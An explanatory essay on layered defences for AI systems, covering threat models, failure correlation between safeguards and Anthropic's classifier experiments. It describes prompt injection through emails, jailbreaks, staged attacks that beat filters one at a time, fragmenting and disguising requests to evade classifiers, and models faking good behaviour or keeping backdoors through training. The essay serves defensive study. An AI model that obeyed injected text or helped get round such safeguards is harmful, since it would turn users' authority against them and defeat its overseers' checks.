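# Layered defences for AI systems against outside attackers, compromised suppliers and insiders

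## What is a layered defence, and what must it protect in an AI system?

Defence in depth means protecting a system with several safeguards, so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. Security specialists call each safeguard a control, whether it is a piece of software or a rule about who may approve a payment. A layer is one or more controls that an attack must get past to cause harm. The glossary entry *defense-in-depth* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines the term as a strategy that uses people, technology and operations to set up barriers throughout an organisation.

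AI systems need layered defences because the model at their centre cannot protect them alone. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) reviewed the usual safeguards for systems built on large language models (the programs behind chatbots) and found a gap in each. Training a model to refuse harmful requests lowers the risk, but cannot guarantee that the model will always distinguish a document it should read from an instruction it should obey. Filters on incoming text stop some attacks, miss others and sometimes block honest users. Natanzi and Tang therefore recommend fixed rules that limit what the system can do, together with statistical safeguards that reduce the remaining risk.

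### Where the idea comes from

Engineers brought defence in depth into nuclear safety in the 1960s and early 1970s, according to *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, 2017). *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by a group that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes how designers began with physical barriers between the radioactive material and the outside world. Nothing protected the barriers themselves, so designers added levels of equipment and procedure around them. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 expanded the scheme to cover severe accidents and emergency planning outside the plant.

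The mature version has five levels. The first is cautious design and good construction, which prevent abnormal operation. The second is monitoring and control systems, which detect abnormal operation and return the plant to normal. The third is dedicated safety systems, the fourth is measures to limit a severe accident, and the fifth is an emergency response outside the plant. The IAEA group still called the principle fundamental in 2024.

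The 1996 report treats independence between the levels as essential, so that a failure at one does not spread to the next. A fire can start an accident and also destroy the equipment that should deal with it, so plants keep duplicate safety lines physically apart. When one cause defeats several layers, it is called a common-cause failure. In computing, the cause may be as small as a stolen administrator account. The group also rejected the argument that a plant may keep running with one element of its defence missing because the others remain. A firm makes the same argument when it switches off a troublesome filter on the grounds that the model already refuses such requests.

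Computer scientists reached similar conclusions in a different way. In 1974 Jerome Saltzer listed five design principles he saw in Multics, an early computer system with many simultaneous users, and a year later he and Michael Schroeder expanded the article into a tutorial, according to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* (2012). In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that they relied on principles because nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, and testers kept breaking into existing ones.

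Their list, by then eight principles long, mostly describes what makes a single barrier good. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task needs. Separation of privilege means requiring two keys to open a lock, so that different people can hold them and "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object for permission. Least common mechanism means minimising the machinery that all users share and depend on. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege and separation of privilege had become standard practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had not thrived.

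The best-known picture of layered defence comes from the study of accidents. In *Human error*, the psychologist Reason (2000) compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes that open, close and move about, and harm usually comes only when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Some holes come from active failures, which are slips and rule-breaking by people at the controls. Others come from latent conditions, which are decisions by designers and managers that can go years without causing harm. At Chernobyl the operators switched off one safety system after another, but Reason argued that virtually all such acts have earlier causes, and that latent conditions are the part an organisation can find and repair before an accident. An example in a computer system is an access key that was issued in a hurry, with far more power than its job requires, and then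 forgotten.

Reason's Swiss cheese model fits attacks less well than accidents. According to *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, the holes in the model open and close at random, and the model focuses on randomness rather than deliberate action. An attacker searches for a hole and can use it again after finding it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued in 1975 that a mechanism has little value as protection if it prevents mistakes but a user can bypass it on purpose. A good record against accidents is therefore weak evidence of how well the same layers will withstand an attack.

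The name seems to come from the military. *DeMISTIfying Infosec* (Teitler, 2016), a trade-press article, credits the US National Security Agency with first applying the old military strategy to computer networks. On that view, the layers are meant to slow down an intruder who has already got in, a more modest aim than keeping everyone out.

### Prevent, detect, contain, recover

A layer can prevent an attack, detect it, contain the damage or help the organisation recover. The IAEA's advisers put prevention first, because measures that keep a nuclear plant in its normal state are generally more effective and predictable than measures that respond once it has left that state. Much the same is true of software. For example, a bank whose software blocks a fraudulent payment does not have to recover the money.

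Recording a break-in can be useful even when a system cannot prevent it. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of a commander who knows that the enemy has seen a military plan and can draw up another. But they noted that computer designers at the time rarely used this approach, because a clever attacker could undo both the damage and the record of it. Logs can still have this weakness, and one that an administrator can edit is poor evidence about that administrator. An alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it in time.

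Containment means assuming that an attack will succeed and limiting how far it can reach, for instance by capping the size of a payment. Recovery returns the system to a state its owners can trust. With AI, this can involve unfamiliar repairs. Natanzi and Tang list changes to the model's instructions, stored memories, version and permissions among the possible fixes, and note that some incidents require operators to quarantine the system's stored memories.

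### A bank's assistant, part by part

Suppose a bank has an AI assistant that answers customers' questions. The assistant calls a hosted model, meaning that an AI developer runs the model on its own servers, and the bank sends text there and receives text back. The calls go through an open-source gateway, software that outside programmers wrote and published for anyone to use. The assistant can read customers' emails and account records, and it can issue refunds. A small team of administrators runs the system.

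*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) defines a language-model system as the software components that put the model to use, including the user interface, the databases and the modules that process input and output. Natanzi and Tang also count the human operators. Under both definitions, most of the system is outside the model.

Suppose a customer complains that the bank has charged her twice for one transfer. The first layer of defence is her user account. Once she logs in, the bank's software can determine whose records the assistant may open. But anyone can reach the assistant without logging in by emailing a customer or the bank, because the assistant reads incoming email.

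The request then reaches the AI gateway, which routes requests from applications to AI models and often holds the access keys. The bank's gateway picks the model, counts usage and can screen text going to and from the model. Every customer's request passes through it, so it is a clear example of the shared machinery that worried Saltzer and Schroeder.

The model receives the question along with its standing instructions, which engineers often call the system prompt. The bank wrote them once, and the software places them before each request. They might tell the model to discuss only the customer's own accounts and to refund only mistaken charges. Natanzi and Tang advise designers to keep passwords and other secrets out of these instructions, on the assumption that outsiders can recover them.

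To answer, the assistant retrieves documents, here the customer's records and her recent emails, and adds them to the text that the model reads. In older software, a careful programmer can keep a database's commands strictly separate from its data. A language model reads everything as one long text, in which the bank's rules, the customer's question and a stranger's email all have the same form. Markers between the passages help, as Natanzi and Tang acknowledge, but they do not form a barrier that an attacker would have to break through.

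Tools are functions that the surrounding software can run when the model requests them. The model only produces text. When that text contains a properly formed request for a refund, the bank's software carries it out. A good place for a layer of defence is between the request and its execution. Natanzi and Tang want ordinary program code, outside the model, to decide whether a proposed action is within the rules.

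To make the payment system carry out a refund, the refund tool must present a token, a digital credential that lets its holder act as a given user or program. Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar mechanism in 1975, an unforgeable ticket that counts as proof of permission for whoever presents it. A thief who copies a token can do anything it permits until it expires or somebody revokes it.

Least privilege limits the damage a thief can do with a stolen token. If the refund token permits only refunds, up to a modest sum and only to the account that paid the original charge, its theft costs the bank a limited amount, however the thief obtained it. If an administrator gave the tool a token for the entire payment system to save time, the same theft could empty accounts. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that least privilege also leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege.

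The last things to protect are the logs. Natanzi and Tang recommend recording which documents the assistant retrieved, what it asked each tool to do, who approved the action and which version of the model was running, as well as the conversation. If the logs recorded less, the bank's investigators might find a strange refund but not the email that led to it. Logs also accumulate customers' private details, so thieves may target the logs themselves.

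All of this depends on packages, the ready-made pieces of software from which programmers assemble a system. Moia and colleagues stress that AI systems inherit the threats that ordinary software faces. They cite ChatGPT, where problems with open-source components leaked users' names, email addresses and payment details without anyone having to trick the model.

The bank's administrators can rewrite the standing instructions, issue tokens, install a new version of the gateway and read the logs. The bank also depends on people outside it, including the programmers who maintain the gateway and the staff of the AI developer. Some of the developer's staff can access the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights has a copy of the model.

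### What the attacker starts with

An outsider is an attacker with no more authorised access than any customer or correspondent has, such as an ordinary account or a way to send text that the assistant will read. Outsiders have two main techniques against the model, jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help it was trained to refuse, as when a customer persuades the bank's assistant to draft a convincing scam letter. Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. For example, a stranger might send a customer an email containing a passage that tells the assistant to send a refund elsewhere.

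Moia and colleagues observe that researchers often use the two terms interchangeably. They do overlap, since an injected instruction can aim to jailbreak the model, but the difference matters for defence. In a jailbreak, the person typing is usually the attacker, who has to get past the model's training to refuse. In the email case, the customer is innocent, and the request may look ordinary because issuing refunds is part of the assistant's job. Natanzi and Tang call this pattern the confused deputy. The customer lends her authority to the assistant, and the attacker's text causes the assistant to use it for the attacker.

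Supply-chain compromise is tampering with a model, package, tool or service before or while the victim uses it. The attacker starts inside a component that the victim chose to run. Natanzi and Tang note that model files are large, opaque and hard to inspect, and that a downloaded model can come with code that runs as soon as the model loads. The bank has no model files of its own, but an altered release of its gateway software could read every request and take the access keys without having to deceive the model.

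An insider is someone who uses authorised access for an unauthorised purpose. Saltzer and Schroeder already thought that the biggest complication in a shared computer system was an intruder who "may be an otherwise legitimate user". A bank administrator can look up a neighbour's balance in the logs, or secretly loosen the assistant's refund rules for a friend, without bypassing any access controls. Natanzi and Tang pair this threat with audit logs, approval procedures and separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone. An administrator who makes an honest mistake is not an insider in this sense, though the damage may look the same at first.

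One attack can move between these categories. Natanzi and Tang describe an attacker who begins as an ordinary user, plants text on a public web page, waits for an assistant to retrieve it and exploits the assistant's behaviour to gain further access. At the bank, a tampered package on an administrator's laptop could copy her token. The attacker would then act with an insider's authority, although no employee had done anything wrong.

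An attacker's starting point also determines how many layers they still have to get past. A dishonest customer faces the gateway's filters, the model's training and the limits on refunds. Someone who has altered the gateway controls the filters and may hold the keys. Someone with an administrator's account might switch off the filters, raise the refund limit and delete the logs in a single session, so three layers that looked separate on the bank's diagram would fail from one cause.

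## When do several layers protect better than one?

A second layer of defence is useful to the extent that it stops attacks the first one misses. Attacks that get past one layer often get past others too, so designers usually overestimate the benefit when they use the common method of multiplying the layers' miss rates (the share of attacks each layer fails to stop).

### The product rule

Two layers fail independently if knowing that one has missed an attack gives no clue about whether the other will miss it. In that case, the chance that every layer misses is the product of their miss rates:

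P(all miss) = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

Suppose the filter in the bank's gateway misses 10% of requests for help with a scam, and the model fails to refuse 10% of them. If these failures are independent, 1% of such requests get past both. A third independent layer with the same miss rate would reduce that to 0.1%.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use the rule to explain the appeal of defence in depth. A single safety technique that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion if they fail independently. But if the ten always fail together, the risk is 10%, which is worse than with the single technique.

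The rule gives the chance that one attempt succeeds, but an outsider may make many. Someone who tries a hundred unrelated attacks, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance that at least one works. The attacker may also be able to beat the layers one at a time. If the system's replies reveal which layer blocked a request, the attacker can find wording that gets past the filter in about ten tries, then keep that wording and spend about ten more tries on the model. This takes roughly twenty tries instead of a hundred. Researchers have used this kind of staged attack against a pipeline of AI safeguards.

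Adding a layer also helps only if that layer can detect the attack in question. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) multiplied the layers' miss rates for an imaginary insurer's AI assistant, using detection rates they made up for illustration. Malicious instructions hidden in a retrieved document got past the model alone 80% of the time. Adding a filter on users' requests reduced this only to 76%, because the filter did not examine retrieved documents. Adding a filter on the assistant's answers reduced it to 42%. Adding a separate model, with no permissions of its own, to read the untrusted documents and pass on a summary reduced it to 4.2%.

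### Attacks that are hard for every layer

In the 1980s, researchers studying software reliability used models to show that separately built components tend to fail together because some inputs are difficult for all of them. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applied these models to intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for signs of a break-in.

For any particular attack x, let θ_A(x) be the chance that layer A misses it and θ_B(x) the chance that layer B does. Suppose the two layers run separately, so that for this one attack their failures are independent. The defender does not know which attack will come next, however, and has to average over all of them. Call the average miss rates Q_A and Q_B. Then:

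P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The first term is the product rule. The second is the covariance, which measures how far the same attacks are hard for both layers. It is positive if attacks that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if A is strong where B is weak.

An invented example shows how large the second term can be. Two layers each miss 10% of attacks on average. Each misses 2.5% of ordinary attacks, which make up four-fifths of the total, and 40% of the hard attacks that make up the rest.

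| | Ordinary attacks (80% of the total) | Hard attacks (20% of the total) | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A misses | 2.5% | 40% | 10% |
| Layer B misses | 2.5% | 40% | 10% |
| Both miss | 0.06% | 16% | 3.25% |

The product rule predicts that 1% of attacks will get past both layers. The true figure is 3.25%, and the covariance accounts for the other 2.25 points. The difference arises because layer A changes the mix of attacks that reaches layer B. Hard attacks are a fifth of what A receives but four-fifths of what it misses. B therefore misses 32.5% of the attacks that A lets through, compared with 10% of attacks in general.

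An attacker who uses only the hard kind of attack succeeds 16% of the time. A third layer with the same strengths and weaknesses would reduce that to 6.4%. It would also reduce the overall joint miss rate to about 1.3%, compared with the 0.1% calculated with the product rule.

Some security specialists object to any use of probabilities for deliberate attacks, because the attacker knows what he is doing. Littlewood and Strigini replied that the defender is still uncertain about what will come next. But they also noted that attackers control the mix of attacks. The 80/20 split in the example could therefore change within a day.

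For this reason, a layer's average miss rate can mislead. A test that reported only "10%" for each of the two layers would hide the most important weakness. Littlewood and Strigini recommended measuring detectors separately for each type of attack and for conditions such as heavy network traffic. They complained that published tests often gave only averages.

### Failures with a single cause

The calculation so far assumes that each layer is at least working when the attack arrives. A common-cause failure breaks that assumption. If c is the chance that one event has disabled every layer, and the layers are otherwise independent, the formula becomes:

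P(all miss) = c + (1 − c) × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

If four layers each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, 0.01% of attacks get past all four. If there is also a 1% chance that a common cause has disabled all four, the figure rises to 1.01%, about a hundred times as high. Adding two more layers that the same cause would disable would make almost no difference, because the 1% chance would remain. Halving that chance would cut the total nearly in half.

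Reliability engineers often describe common-cause failures with a beta factor. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) defines this as the chance that, when one channel (here, a layer) fails, a common cause disables the others too. If a layer misses 10% of attacks and its beta factor is 10%, at least 1% of attacks will get through however many similar layers the designer adds.

Whether components fail together depends on the attack as well as the design. Littlewood and Strigini illustrated this with the internet's 13 root name servers, the machines at the top of its address directory. The service survives as long as one of them does. A fire at one site doesn't affect the others. If each server has a different strong password, an intruder must do 13 times as much work to guess them all as to guess one. But an intruder who finds a flaw in software that all the servers run can break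 into all 13 with hardly any more effort than breaking into one. And if corrupting one server would corrupt the whole set, the extra servers weaken security, because the attacker can choose among 13 ways in.

Layers built from AI models can fail together for reasons that a system diagram doesn't show. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that a judge model may fall for the same input as the model it is judging if both come from the same family. Filters trained mainly on English can also share a blind spot. If the input filter cannot parse Telugu written in Latin letters, the output filter may not be able to either.

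Buying models from different companies may not solve this. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that organisations with separate management, funding and staff can still license the same model or use models trained on the same public data. Goel and colleagues, whom Ghanem cites, found that models' errors were becoming more alike as the models became more capable. Ghanem therefore wants engineers to measure independence for each pair of components. His measure, designed for AI systems that write code and others that check it, divides the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if the components failed independently. In the invented example above, that ratio is 3.25.

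### Redundancy and diversity

Redundancy means having more than one component that can do a job, and diversity means making those components deliberately different. Two identical copies of a filter protect against a broken server, but an attack that gets past one copy will usually get past the other.

Separation, one of three approaches that Littlewood and Strigini distinguished, keeps components away from shared causes of failure, for example by giving them different power supplies, administrators or development teams. At best, a designer can expect the components to fail independently, and even that is unlikely, because components that receive the same inputs are still likely to fail on some of the same ones.

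Forced diversity makes the components work differently, for example by requiring two teams to use different algorithms. Littlewood and Strigini drew on a model by Littlewood and Miller in which forcing such differences can only help, other things being equal. In that model, components that fail on different inputs can in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

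Tailored diversity goes further, and requires knowledge of the attacks. The designer finds out which attacks the existing layers are likely to miss and adds a layer that is especially good at stopping them. In the invented example, suppose the designer replaces layer B with layer C, which misses 15% of ordinary attacks but only 5% of hard ones. C is worse than B by itself, since it misses 13% of attacks on average. But A and C together miss 0.7%, compared with 3.25% for A and B. An attacker who uses only hard attacks now succeeds 2% of the time instead of 16%.

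The tailored pair is also safer if the assumptions are wrong. For any type of attack, two layers together cannot miss more than the better layer misses alone. Adding up these limits across attack types shows that A and C together miss at most 3% of attacks, even if their failures within each type overlap as much as possible. The same limit for A and B is 10%, so in the worst case layer B adds no protection.

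The two layers that score best individually may not make the best pair. In Yang's test, two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of harmful agent actions and together missed 5.2%, while fixed rules combined with one judge missed 1.3%. No attacker in the test adapted to the checks.

### Programs written by separate teams

The best-known test of independence concerned accidental faults. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system accepts the answer that most of them give. Supporters hoped that teams working separately would make different mistakes.

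In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students did not communicate about the work. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases and was then tested on a million random ones. The programs were individually very reliable, but more than one failed on the same case substantially more often than independence predicted. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming "must be used with care". Some supporters of the technique attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed what they did.

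In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They kept the specification, the 200 trial cases and the million random tests, but replaced the students with five agent systems running 23 models. Each combination of system and model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the trial cases.

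Twenty-seven of these 48 programs made no errors in the million tests. But at least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, when about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the shared failures came from a single mistake in geometry. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of them calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

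Forcing diversity by changing the programming language or the agent system did not stop programs from failing together. Of the 158 pairs whose programs came from different agent systems and both failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs, because both programs had the same mistake in the same difficult part of the task.

Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and counted the inputs on which at least two of the three were wrong. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. They regard this as strong evidence that the method is useful.

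The benefit of voting looks smaller once one very poor program is excluded. That program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures, and without it the average for a single program would have been about 173. Most of the improvement came from outvoting this program, which more testing might have caught. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because two of their three members shared the geometry mistake. An attacker who knew about that mistake could send only inputs that trigger it, and those groups would then fail every time.

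Voting also differs from a stack of filters, and Littlewood and Strigini noted that it is comparatively rare in security. In the simplest arrangement they describe for intrusion detectors, any one detector can raise the alarm. An attack then has to get past every layer instead of a majority, so a single layer that works differently from the others can stop it. The experiments are therefore better evidence that separately built components share mistakes than of how much protection a stack of filters gives.

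How much protection extra layers add is hard to predict. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed the field in *Modelling software design diversity* and found clear evidence that diverse programs are more reliable than single ones, but no agreement on how much more. Testing the combined layers directly works well enough when they miss 1% of attacks, since a few thousand trials will show plenty of misses. But nobody could run enough tests to confirm a miss rate as low as one in ten billion. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that, at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separate programs fail independently.

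### Do AI safety techniques fail together?

Dung and Mai asked the same question about methods for keeping powerful AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. They considered seven methods and seven conditions under which a method might fail, then judged which conditions threaten which methods. They reasoned from published research and ran no experiments.

Three of the methods fit easily into the way companies already train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. A second version uses ratings from an AI model. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. Dung and Mai judge that all three could fail under the same five conditions:

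- the model's abilities grow very large or jump suddenly
- the model learns early on to fake good behaviour
- narrow extra training makes the model misbehave broadly
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing one
- good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations

If this is right, using all three methods together provides much less protection than the product rule suggests. Dung and Mai cite some evidence for this concern from an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues on a model with a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. Training on human feedback, good examples and hostile inputs could together fail to remove the backdoor.

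Other combinations look better in theory, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In AI debate, two systems argue in front of a human judge, which might expose a model that is faking good behaviour. Representation engineering changes patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Dung and Mai judge that each technique covers most of the other's weaknesses, although both could fail if good behaviour does not carry over to new situations. They also rate two costlier proposals highly, one of which is an AI that explains and predicts but does not act.

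The argument is weakest where it infers shared failures from shared conditions. Two methods may both be vulnerable to sudden jumps in ability without failing on the same occasions. In the invented example, layers A and B had the same weakness, yet B still stopped 60% of the hard attacks that A missed. Estimating the combined risk requires knowing how likely each condition is and how often the methods fail when it occurs. Dung and Mai provide neither, and counting conditions gives an unlikely one the same weight as a nearly certain one.

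The details are also provisional for other reasons. One of the seven conditions, that developers will not pay the cost of a method, would prevent them from adopting it rather than cause it to fail in use. The ratings for debate and the two expensive proposals are forecasts, since nobody has yet shown them working in a leading general-purpose system. The paper is also inconsistent about iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task among weaker AI systems and uses the results to train a stronger one. The table lists this method as safe from deception and from collusion between AI systems, but according to the text it may be prone to both.

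Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and deliberately leave out monitoring, safety testing and controls imposed from outside the model. Those layers are the most likely to be exceptions to the pattern. For example, ordinary software that limits the size of refunds works the same way whether the bank's model is honest, confused or deceitful. Dung and Mai's claim is most convincing as a warning against counting similar kinds of training as separate layers.

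### When another layer costs more than it saves

False alarms accumulate as layers are added. If any layer can block a request, an honest customer has to get past all of them. When the layers' false alarm rates are f₁, f₂ and so on, and the errors are independent, the chance of wrongly blocking an honest request is:

P(false alarm) = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)

A filter with a 2% false alarm rate blocks one legitimate request in 50, and five such filters together block almost one in ten. In Darapaneni and colleagues' study of an imaginary insurer, two filters wrongly blocked 4.9% of legitimate requests.

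Overlap between layers increases missed attacks but reduces false alarms. Two filters that flag the same innocent phrases block fewer people in total than two that flag different ones. A designer who chooses very different layers to miss fewer attacks may therefore have to accept more false alarms.

The bank could require two alarms before it blocks anything. Two independent filters with 2% false alarm rates would then block only 0.04% of honest requests. But an attack would need to get past only one layer, and with layers A and B it would succeed 16.75% of the time instead of 3.25%. The bank could instead send a human reviewer any request that raises only one alarm. This takes staff time, and Ghanem warns that a reviewer who sees the machine's result before forming a view is no longer independent of it.

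Whether a layer is worth adding depends on how many extra attacks it stops and how many honest requests it blocks. Attacks are usually rare compared with honest requests, so even a low false alarm rate can block many honest requests for each extra attack stopped. Suppose the bank's assistant handles a million requests a month, of which a thousand are attacks, and layers A and B together miss about 32 attacks. A third layer of the same kind would stop about 20 of those. If it also has a 2% false alarm rate, it could block up to 20,000 honest requests, or about a thousand for each extra attack it stops.

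If each successful attack costs the bank £5,000 and each wrongly blocked customer costs £2, the third layer saves about £100,000 a month and costs about £40,000, so it is worth having. But if the bank has already capped refunds so that no attack can take more than £100, the layer saves only about £2,000 a month, far less than it costs.

Besides false alarms, Littlewood and Strigini counted the expense of owning each extra detector and the computing time it uses. A new layer also gives attackers more software to target. If it reads every request or holds access keys, they can use it to get in, as happened with a tampered release of the LiteLLM gateway. When one administrator account can switch off all five of the bank's filters, requiring two people to approve any change to them protects the bank more than adding a sixth.

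## What stops outsiders from misusing a model through its own interface?

Most outsiders reach an AI model the way its customers do, through a chat page or an API (a connection that lets other software send requests to the model). They can ask for what they want directly, without breaking into anything or hiding instructions in a document the model will read. The developer has to pick out a few harmful requests from millions of ordinary ones, and the largest developers use several layers of defence to do it. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, noted that Anthropic and OpenAI already protected Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 this way.

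### One request, layer by layer

The first layer of defence checks the account before the user sends a request. The developer can check the customer's country, payment card and internet connection, and can ask for proof of identity. These checks matter because a vaccine laboratory and someone planning an attack may use the same words to ask how to make a virus spread more easily. The results also determine the account's access tier, meaning which models and which kinds of help it can have. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, the owner of an account that shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country may have to verify their identity, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail this check.

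The request then goes to an input classifier, a model that scores text and blocks any it rates as harmful. It can stop a request before the main model starts to respond. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, the input classifier is also meant to catch attempts to get round the classifier that checks the output.

The model itself may refuse a harmful request because its developer trained it to. It has to interpret a request to answer it, so it may recognise a purpose that a smaller classifier missed. But an attacker can also persuade it to help. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes hackers who got Claude's help by claiming to be running defensive tests for legitimate security firms.

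As a model processes text, a probe can check its activations, the numbers it computes internally. A probe is a very small classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. The attacker chooses the words but does not see the activations. McKenzie and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers disguised the activations too, so probes do not give complete protection.

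An output classifier checks the model's answer, so it can catch a reply that is plainly a laboratory protocol even if the question looked innocent. If it checks the text as the model produces it, it can stop the answer partway.

Each of these checks covers a single conversation. A review of the account's history can reveal a pattern that builds up over weeks, or a link between accounts that share a payment method. This review is slower, and by then the attacker may already have some of what they wanted.

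Suspending an account limits how many attempts an attacker can make. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, suspending the account after ten attempts instead of a hundred cuts the chance that at least one works from 63% to about 10%, as long as the attacker cannot open another account.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's 2025 system put an input classifier and an output classifier around Claude. The system's "constitution" is a written description of the content it should allow and forbid. Anthropic used the constitution to generate artificial training examples, so the company can prepare the classifiers for a new threat by changing the description and retraining them.

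Anthropic's post announcing *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of testing by people looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works on most of the harmful questions in a field. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power. An updated version refused an extra 0.38% of requests and added about 23% to computing costs. The post's evidence that this version was as robust as the prototype came from artificial tests.

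In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the design again and found two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through innocent material, so that the input classifier received the request only in fragments. They could also get the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so that it made sense only alongside the question, which the output classifier never received.

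Such tricks make the model less useful to the attacker. Two attacks that combined fragments with disguise cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. The loss varied so much that Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find versions that weaken the model less.

Their solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. To compare designs, they had testers look for a single method that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models graded each answer against a list of criteria. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. A method that worked on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

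| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in real traffic | Computing cost (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

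The first row shows a rebuilt version of the 2025 design, so its refusal rate differs from the 0.38% that Anthropic reported earlier. Four of the 13 vulnerabilities in that version worked on all eight questions, and testers took an average of 27 hours to find each one. The exchange classifier had one such vulnerability, which took 100 hours to find.

A cascade sends everything through a cheap classifier and passes only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. The cheap stage can raise many false alarms, because an alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. In the final design, the cheap stage is a probe, which escalates about 5.5% of traffic. The system then combines the two raw scores:

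final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. For a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each piece of text, compared with eight billion for a small separate classifier. Anthropic put the extra computation for the whole system at about 1%.

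The probe also makes different mistakes from a text classifier. On about 7,000 exchanges saved from earlier human testing, its scores agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. A probe and a small text classifier together let through fewer attacks than the two text classifiers did. The covariance formula predicts this benefit when layers are weak against different attacks. The result may slightly overstate the combination's advantage, because the researchers chose the weighting on the same data they used to measure it, and nobody was adapting attacks to the probe.

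The live tests are harder to interpret than the table makes them look. At the rate in the first row, testers would have found three or four high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could be partly luck. The rewards and the questions also changed between rounds. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final design in 1,736 hours of testing. Nobody in the reward programme found one for the two-stage cascade either, but expert testers outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

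The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and includes requests that the system correctly flagged. At that rate, a service that handles ten million requests a day would refuse 5,000 of them. In the tests, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, so biologists and chemists are likely to be refused more often than other customers.

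### Beating the layers one at a time

McKenzie and colleagues, mostly from the research organisation FAR.AI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), built their own pipelines because companies keep theirs private. Each pipeline put an input classifier and an output classifier around Qwen3-14B, a model whose weights anyone can download. They set the thresholds so that each pipeline refused 15% of harmless queries, which favoured the defence. They call this rate impractically high for most uses.

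The hardest test used ClearHarm, a set of requests with no plausible innocent purpose. An attack counted as successful only if the model's answer received the highest possible harm score. Many pipelines made from published safety classifiers did badly even against standard attacks. The best pipeline used Gemma 2, a general-purpose model, with written instructions and a few examples. It did better than ShieldGemma, a specialised safety model that Google made from the same base model.

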